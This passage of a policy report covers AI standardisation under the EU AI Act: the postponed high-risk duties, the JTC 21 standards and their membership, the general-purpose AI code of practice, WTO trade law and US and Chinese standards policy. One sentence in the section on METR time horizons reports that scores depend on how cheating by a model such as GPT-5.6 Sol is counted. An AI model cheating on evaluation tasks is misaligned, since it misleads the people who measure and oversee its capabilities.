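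| Record-keeping through logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A separate document |

Two of these, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* (2026), were still drafts in July 2026. The title of the second now mentions only logging, so human oversight and information for users may need another document.

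The missing standards include those most directly about how a system behaves. The committee finished the management standard first, probably because it could build on ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. It had no comparable precedents for the accuracy of a language model or the robustness of an agent.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for the postponement in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. According to recital 40, these delays put the effective application of the duties at risk and could significantly raise the cost of complying. Delays in standards and in arrangements for national supervision and conformity assessment had already made compliance more burdensome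 than expected, according to recital 2.

The duties for AI systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The duties for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have started the duties a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with these two dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead. If the remaining standards are late again, the duties will apply anyway unless lawmakers pass another amendment. Companies may well ask for one, since the EU has already postponed the duties once for this reason.

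The delay will last longer than 16 months for some systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, as long as their design does not change significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2031 without meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. The exemption existed before the amendment, but the later date extends it to another 16 months of new products. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

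The exemption could also discourage improvements, because a significant redesign would bring the program under the full set of duties. This matters less for software that developers must rebuild often to stay competitive.

### What the delay cost and what it may have avoided

Critics of standards see this delay as a clear harm. The EU had decided that people needed protection from certain AI systems, and a shortage of standards helped to postpone that protection. During the extra 16 months, a rejected applicant cannot rely on the Act's requirements for accurate data, human oversight or adequate testing, although older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

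Critics can also argue that the duties could have applied before the standards were ready. CEN-CENELEC's draft states that EU law words its essential requirements so that assessors can check conformity "even in the absence of harmonized standards". A company can use its own method if it can justify the result. The Commission also had the power to write common specifications when the standards fell behind, but recital 40 lists these specifications as late too.

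The amendment itself introduced new rules without waiting for standards. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general-purpose systems that foreseeably produce such images if the developer has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Examples in Recital 12 include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse and filtering its output. Developers have just over four months to prepare and no harmonised standard to follow.

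This example has limits, because everyone can recognise most of the images the ban is meant to prevent. It is much harder to say when a hiring program is accurate enough. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 4 percent of qualified applicants under 50 and 7 percent of those over 50. One national authority might accept this because human recruiters do worse, while another might order the company to withdraw the program. A company that wanted to comply could not tell in advance which view would prevail.

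Supporters of the postponement argue that applying the duties before usable standards existed would have caused this kind of guesswork across the EU. Recital 40 warns of "divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules across Member States". Large companies could have hired lawyers to defend whatever they were already doing, and smaller ones might have bought generic compliance documents that had no effect on their products. If so, keeping the original date would have added little protection.

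There is little evidence for either view. The recitals rest on the Commission's experience and on consultations, and many of the businesses consulted would have had to pay for compliance. The recitals are good evidence that companies found the situation difficult, but they contain no estimate of how many people the duties would have protected, and critics have none either. Nobody has counted the harm from high-risk systems in a way that would show how much of it 16 months of weak compliance might have prevented.

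Even weak compliance usually prevents more harm than no duty at all. The postponement would make people safer only if early duties did some damage, for example by moving engineers from testing to paperwork, or by leading companies to copy a poor method and then keep it. The history of the password rules shows that this can happen, but that argument does not appear in the recitals. The reasons given there are mainly cost and orderly application, which are legitimate concerns but different from safety.

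The argument about paper compliance also applies to systems with standards. EN 18286 requires a great deal of documentation, and the draft requires the documents describing the quality management system to be "written for an audience of auditors". The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped develop the standard, still expects it to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Nobody can test this prediction until companies have used the standard for some time.

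Delays in setting up national authorities also weaken the critics' case, because some countries would have had nobody to enforce the duties even if every standard had been ready in 2025. Lawmakers cited both problems and did not say whether the late standards alone would have led to a postponement.

In aviation, EASA kept machine learning out of the most critical functions while the necessary methods were missing, which delayed products. Under the AI Act, companies could keep selling their products while the missing standards delayed their legal duties. The difference is partly practical, because aircraft makers already needed approval for every design, while companies were selling hiring software long before the Act. Banning all such software until the standards were ready would have been extreme. But a law can specify in advance whether late standards will delay products or duties, and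 companies have more reason to help finish the standards if they can't sell their products until then.

The EU could also have started with duties that need little new science, such as keeping logs and naming the people responsible for risks, and postponed the requirements on accuracy and robustness. Instead, the amendment postponed the whole group of high-risk duties. A staggered start would have been more complicated for companies, but it would have protected people sooner where the lack of test methods was no obstacle.

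Better evidence may come after December 2027. If only some articles have standards by then, researchers could compare how consistently national authorities enforce articles with and without them. Enforcement of the ban on sexual images will provide an earlier test. If authorities treat similar cases alike without a standard, there will be less reason to fear uneven enforcement, at least for rules about a clearly defined harm.

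### How much AI changed in 41 months

The Commission made its request two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. METR's time horizons for software tasks give an idea of how much AI changed while the committee worked. METR put GPT-4's at 3.5 minutes. In spring 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, over 270 times as long.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the second figure is best read as a lower bound. The result can also depend heavily on how METR scores cheating, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

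The comparison is also weak evidence of whether EN 18286 is out of date. The standard does not assume that an AI system can work for three minutes or for 16 hours. It requires someone to watch for changes in the technology and to reconsider the company's procedures when the company adds or substantially modifies a system. These requirements made sense for the models of 2023 and still do. Many high-risk systems, such as programs that score loan applications, are much simpler than the models METR tests and have changed more slowly.

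The gap is more serious for standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A test for a system that answers one question at a time does not show whether an agent will stay within its instructions during a day of unsupervised work. The draft of EN 18286 lists supporting documents on evaluating language processing and computer vision, but none specifically on agents. The planned tests may cover only part of what a hiring agent does when it searches for candidates, writes to them and arranges interviews.

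The remaining standards also have little time. EN 18286 took about a year to get from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a standard must reach public enquiry by about December 2026 to take effect when the first duties apply in December 2027, and even then companies would have no time to prepare. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so CEN and CENELEC may need an extension. In recital 21, the European Union also calls on the Commission to request documents that combine the AI Act with the rules for particular products. These documents are supposed to build on harmonised standards that have already been cited in the Official Journal, but most of those standards do not exist yet.

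### A faster route for general-purpose models

Under the Act, developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can follow a code of practice instead of waiting for harmonised standards. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with around 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. They held their first plenary meeting on 30 September 2024 and published the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later.

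The code was also late, missing the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. But it came out about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, as scheduled, on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine companies for breaches until a year later, which gave them some time to adjust.

Comparing nine months with 41 exaggerates the difference, because work on the standards began before the Act was final. If we count from August 2024, when the Act came into force, EN 18286 took more than 26 months to reach citation, which is still much longer than the code took. The code's drafters could revise the text after each round of comments without national votes, and they were writing for a few dozen companies with similar products. EN 18286 has to work for many more companies, in sectors from policing to education.

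OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements and find its own way to show that it does.

The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Under Recital 41 of the European Union's amendment, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Developers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, and the Commission has endorsed this one. The Commission would find it awkward to penalise a company for following a text it had endorsed, but following the code does not shift the burden of proof to the authorities.

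Some of the code's language is also vague. One commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for managing risks, provide enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission published a study of how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). According to the study, the rule that most needs clarification is the one on responsibilities, which distinguishes between overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and independently checking that it works. The study adds a detailed checklist and a list of priorities. Some of the work that a standards committee does before publication was therefore done after developers had started applying the code.

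This order has a safety advantage because developers had to begin managing risks while experts were still refining the details. It works better for duties where a reasonable first attempt does some good, such as assigning responsibility for risks, than for tests that could give false reassurance. The Commission could do the same for the missing high-risk standards by publishing interim specifications before December 2027. If a group started in January 2027 and took as long as the code did, it would finish in October, leaving companies about two months to prepare.

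## Who writes international standards and how far they bind

If the European Commission published interim specifications for high-risk AI, its officials would decide what the text required. Harmonised standards, by contrast, come from JTC 21, and many of its experts work for companies that will have to follow those standards. Critics think these companies weaken the rules. States are under pressure from trade law to base their regulations on international standards, so a weak text could then spread. There is fairly good evidence that companies have a large presence on the committee, but much less on how far they have changed its standards.

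### How a committee's membership can weaken its text

Standards bodies generally don't pay the experts who write their standards. The experts' employers cover their salaries and travel, and often a membership fee to the national standards body. Employers are most willing to pay when they expect a standard to affect their profits.

Suppose a draft clause would require outside testing of hiring programs for bias. It would cost five large vendors €2 million a year each and spare 100,000 job applicants an average loss of €200. The clause is worth having, because the applicants would gain €20 million and the vendors would lose €10 million. But each vendor has good reason to spend €150,000 a year on an expert to argue against it, while no applicant would spend more than €200 to defend it. Trade unions and consumer groups can speak for the applicants, though usually with far smaller budgets than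 the vendors have.

Consensus gives the vendors' experts more influence. Under ISO/IEC rules, the chair has to try to resolve sustained opposition, even though it is not a veto, and the quickest way is often to soften the clause. For example, "shall have an outside body test the program" might become "should consider outside testing". Experts who want to protect current practice can also keep a requirement out of the text by delaying it.

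Companies can shape a standard before anyone objects to it. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy submit it, and it becomes the starting point. Such a policy may be the best practice available, but a company is very unlikely to propose a requirement that its own products fail.

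The employers of the people who draft standards do not all want weak ones. A company that sells testing services gains from a clause that requires tests, and a large developer may welcome an expensive requirement that smaller rivals can't afford. Who employs the drafters is therefore a reason to check a draft for omissions, but it doesn't prove that the draft is weak.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

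CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying in the EU, made its own by searching online for people who claimed to be involved, many of whom discussed the work on LinkedIn. It found 143:

| Group | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
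| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM and two from Amazon. Huawei also had four. More than half of the representatives came from European companies, but most of these companies had only one.

The method could easily miss some kinds of member. A consultant has a commercial reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, while a civil servant may never mention it. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at over 300. If the committee had 200 members, the search missed 57 of them, and companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39 to 68 percent of the committee, depending on who those 57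 were. With 300 members, the range is 26 to 78 percent.

The European Commission's accounts differ. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants. In February 2026 it reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed in between. But the Commission gave no response rate, and the "independents" may include people whom Corporate Europe Observatory would count as consultants. Outsiders can't check the results because they are on an internal platform.

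A head count is also a poor measure of influence. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch, and so place experts in several delegations. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

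Smaller interest groups also hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the group on inclusiveness.

To find out whether companies weakened a standard, researchers would have to trace its clauses from draft to draft and identify who asked for each change. CEN and CENELEC keep the documents they would need confidential.

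### Two judgments on harmonised standards

Public access to such papers depends partly on whether harmonised standards are law. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that question in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*. An Irish builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt in a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which made it swell and damage the building. The case depended partly on an Irish standard that implemented a European harmonised one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body.

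In James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt, the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such standards form part of EU law. The Commission requests the standard, monitors its preparation and gives it legal effect by citing it in the Official Journal. But the Court also held that the presumption of conformity concerned access to the EU market, and did not settle whether the stone Irish Asphalt had supplied was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. By similar reasoning, a company that follows a harmonised AI standard could still lose a contract claim from a dissatisfied customer.

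Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because standards bodies sell these texts and claim copyright in them. In March 2024, the Court ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

The Commission interprets this judgment narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect, and that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites the finished version. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the Official Journal has now cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, so on the Commission's own argument the public has a right to its text. But the same argument leaves the drafts and minutes closed, so a citizen could read the final requirement without learning whether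 an earlier draft was stricter or who wanted it changed.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

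Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, addressed the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this difficult to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court required "detailed monitoring" of their work.

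The Commission accepted in its February 2026 reply that it must monitor the process and review the finished drafts, but maintained that it does not write them. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

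The Commission rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission argued would exclude every company that provides AI systems. It also argued that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The argument about conflicts of interest supports letting company experts take part, but it is a poor reason to keep their employers secret, because an engineer can declare an employer and still participate. The case for keeping some of the discussions confidential is stronger, since experts may be less willing to describe their products' faults if rivals and journalists can read the minutes. CEN and CENELEC could protect those details while still publishing affiliations and the reasons for important changes.

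In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. On 27 November she made a formal public request, announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She addressed it to the Commission because her mandate does not cover private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, but she cannot compel the Commission to comply.

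### What company experts know, and who can overrule them

Committees need company experts because much of the knowledge about AI systems is inside companies. Suppose a committee of lawyers and campaigners required a developer to record every calculation a model makes, so that investigators could later explain its answers. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or word fragment it produces. The records would be enormous, and investigators couldn't interpret most of them. An engineer who runs such a model could suggest logging more useful information, such as the model's version, the request, the documents the model consulted and the actions it took.

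The Commission adds that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, so it is reasonable for them to take part. This justifies giving them seats, but it does not show what share of the seats they should have. Job applicants and patients do not use the standards, yet they bear much of the harm if the requirements are too weak.

Several checks apply after the experts finish a draft. The national standards bodies vote on it. During the public enquiry, people and organisations in member countries can comment even if they don't belong to their national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The Commission can refuse to cite the standard. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

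The EU also funds organisations that represent other interests. The Commission's annual operating grants average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC, but this money must cover their standards work on every subject, from toys to machinery. They still report difficulty with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

These checks are better at catching a bad clause than a missing one. A person who reads a draft during the enquiry can object to its wording, but may never learn that the committee considered and dropped a stricter test. To recover from its delays, JTC 21 also adopted strict time limits for dealing with comments, which leave less time to examine objections from people without a seat on the committee.

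The Commission's review is the strongest check, because companies lose the presumption of conformity if the Commission refuses to cite a standard. Its reviewers use a checklist to assess whether the tests are reproducible and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices. But a clear and reproducible test can have a lenient pass mark. The AI Act requires the risk that remains after safety measures to be "acceptable" but sets no numerical limit, so a committee can choose a lenient one without contradicting the Act.

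### What the international level adds

An international standard spares companies from meeting a different rule in each country. Suppose a small company wants to sell a program that reads X-rays in ten countries, each of which requires its own €80,000 test. Testing for all ten would cost €800,000. If all ten accepted the same test, the company would spend €80,000. Even a test three times as thorough, at three times the price, would save it €560,000. A shared standard saves much less if regulators don't accept each other's results and each insists on using its own laboratory.

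International standards can also help countries that have few AI specialists. A small health ministry that could not write its own test for medical AI can adopt an international one, to the benefit of its hospitals. Without the international standard, the ministry might well have no test.

A poor standard can spread in the same way. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the ITU, a UN agency. Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. These countries often have little influence on the drafting, so nobody may notice that a standard doesn't suit them. The joint tests by government institutes showed how this can happen. An automatic marker that matched human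 judgements in some languages made many more doubtful ones in Japanese and Telugu.

### When trade law favours an international standard

Trade law gives even large, expert countries a reason to follow international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires states to use relevant existing international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about products. A state is exempt if a standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving its legitimate aims. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues certain aims, such as safety, and accords with international standards is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

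A dispute about tinned fish shows how Article 2.4 works. In 1989 the European Communities (EC), the EU's predecessor at the WTO, reserved the name "sardines" on tins for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish caught mainly in European waters. Peru exported a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, allowed sellers to call such fish sardines if they added a country, a region or the name of the species, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru challenged the EC rule at the WTO, and the Appellate Body decided the case, *EC–Sardines*, in September 2002.

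The Appellate Body agreed that the European rule was a technical regulation and that the Codex standard was relevant, since it covered both fish. It also held that a standard can count under the agreement even if the body that adopted it did not reach consensus. The EC had not used the standard as a basis for its rule, because the rule contradicted the standard by banning a name that Codex allowed.

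The case then depended on whether the Codex standard was effective, meaning capable of achieving the EC's aims, and appropriate, meaning suitable for them. Those aims were to protect consumers, keep the market transparent and promote fair competition. The EC argued that European consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The evidence did not establish this, and a label such as "Pacific sardines" would tell shoppers what they were buying. The EC lost, and in 2003 it changed its rule to allow the name "sardines" together with the scientific name of the species.

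The Appellate Body also reversed the panel's ruling on the burden of proof. The panel had asked the EC to show that the standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body held that the complaining country must instead show that the standard is both effective and appropriate. Peru succeeded, but the rule protects states with stricter laws. A complainant must show that the international standard would achieve the defending state's own aims, and it is not enough that most countries are content with it.

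Suppose an international standard allowed a medical program to miss 5 percent of tumours, and a country allowed it to miss no more than 1 percent. An exporter's government could challenge the national limit. But if the country's aim was to keep missed tumours to 1 percent or less, a standard that permits 5 percent could hardly be an effective way to achieve it. The country would have more trouble defending its limit if it couldn't explain why it needed the lower figure, or if its test excluded mainly foreign products.

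A weak standard is therefore more likely to discourage a strict law than to defeat one in court. A ministry that copies the standard has the benefit of Article 2.5, while one that goes further may have to answer complaints from trading partners. A small country may decide that a stricter law isn't worth the dispute. WTO enforcement is also weaker than in 2002, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which hasn't been able to hear appeals since December 2019. Some members have agreed on a substitute, but in disputes it doesn't cover, a losing state can leave the case unresolved by appealing. No WTO panel has yet applied the sardine test to an AI standard.

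### Two meanings of risk

Europe has already declined to rely on an international AI standard because of a disagreement over what "risk" means. ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guide to managing AI risk, builds on ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad, so the chance that a product sells far better than expected counts as a risk. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its rules for high-risk systems concern people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

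The two definitions can lead a company to opposite decisions. Suppose a fault in a hiring program rejects 200 qualified applicants a year, who lose an average of €3,000 in pay. One in 100 sues and wins €20,000. The fault costs the company €40,000 a year and the applicants €600,000. Correcting it would cost €150,000. A company that considered only its own finances would leave the fault in place, while one that considered the harm to applicants would correct it.

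ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess how their systems affect individuals, such as the applicants, and society. A company could also make fair treatment one of its objectives, which would give it a reason under either definition to correct the fault. But the standard lets the company choose how much weight to give this objective. Under the AI Act, the company has to protect applicants whether or not doing so helps the business.

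This difference is one reason the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The Commission still expects some other international standards to suit European law, partly because European experts helped write them. CEN and CENELEC can submit these standards for citation.

If another country challenged this choice at the WTO, the EU would have a better case than it had in the sardines dispute. EN 18286 is voluntary, and Article 2.4 covers compulsory rules. Under the agreement's separate code for standards bodies, they have a similar duty to start from international standards, but can depart from them for reasons such as "an insufficient level of protection". A complainant would have to show that the international standard, under which companies set most of their own limits, can achieve the Act's aim of protecting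 people. It could still argue that Europe should have added its legal requirements to the international text instead of writing a separate one.

### American and Chinese policy

The United States and China both treat AI standards as a source of national influence, but organise the work differently. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, represents the United States at ISO and runs the secretariat of SC 42. Since 1996, US law has required federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. Industry is supposed to lead, while the government funds research and sends experts.

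The current administration has kept this approach and made its goals more openly competitive. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, criticised several international bodies, including the ITU, for promoting burdensome rules and for allowing Chinese companies to influence standards on facial recognition and surveillance. It nonetheless told officials to use the American position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values, and to counter authoritarian influence. NIST's drafts for SC 42 are an example of this policy, because whoever supplies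 the first text has an advantage in negotiations.

A government agency, the Standardization Administration, represents China at ISO. The national standardisation plan of 2021 aimed to convert more than 85 percent of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025. Guidelines for the AI industry, issued in 2024, set targets of creating at least 50 new national and industry standards and helping to write at least 20 international ones by 2026. In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, China published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. It supports work on AI standards at ISO, IEC and the ITU, and, unlike the American plan, gives the United Nations a central role in AI governance.

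Such targets are a poor guide to safety. A country can reach a target of 20 international standards by proposing several narrow ones where one broad standard would be more useful, and the count does not measure whether anyone follows them. American dominance would not by itself make AI safer either. If negotiators on each side judge a clause by which country proposed it, they could reject a good safety test.

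Both governments still have a reason to keep using the same committees, because their companies want to sell abroad and a standard that only one bloc recognises is less useful to exporters. The governments may therefore agree more easily on terminology, version records and test methods than on how much risk to accept.

### The cost of different national rules

In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for generative AI services. A chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. These are clearer pass marks than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But the content that developers must prevent includes violations of "core socialist values" as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy. A country with different aims could adopt the method and the percentages,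 but would want a different list of questions.

A shared method would still be useful. Laboratories in both countries could draw samples and report results in the same way, and each government could add its own questions and limits. A company would have to run two sets of questions but could use the same software and staff for both. This would be much cheaper than two unrelated testing systems, and neither country would have to accept the other's politics.

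Rules that differ only in strictness also cause fewer problems than they seem to. If one country allows a detector to miss 3 percent of pedestrians and another only 1 percent, a manufacturer can build every car to the stricter limit. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide because separate products would cost more. The effect is weaker for software because a developer can often turn off a safeguard outside Europe by changing one setting.

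Contradictory rules are harder to comply with. One country might require a developer to keep users' conversations for a year so that investigators can study incidents, while another requires it to delete them after 30 days to protect privacy. The developer then has to run separate systems or leave one market. An international committee could help by defining an incident record that omits the user's identity, which might satisfy both laws without settling how much privacy people should have.

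Separate rules also have a safety benefit, because a regulator in one country might find a fault in medical AI that a regulator in another missed. Patients in other countries benefit only if the regulators test differently and warn one another.
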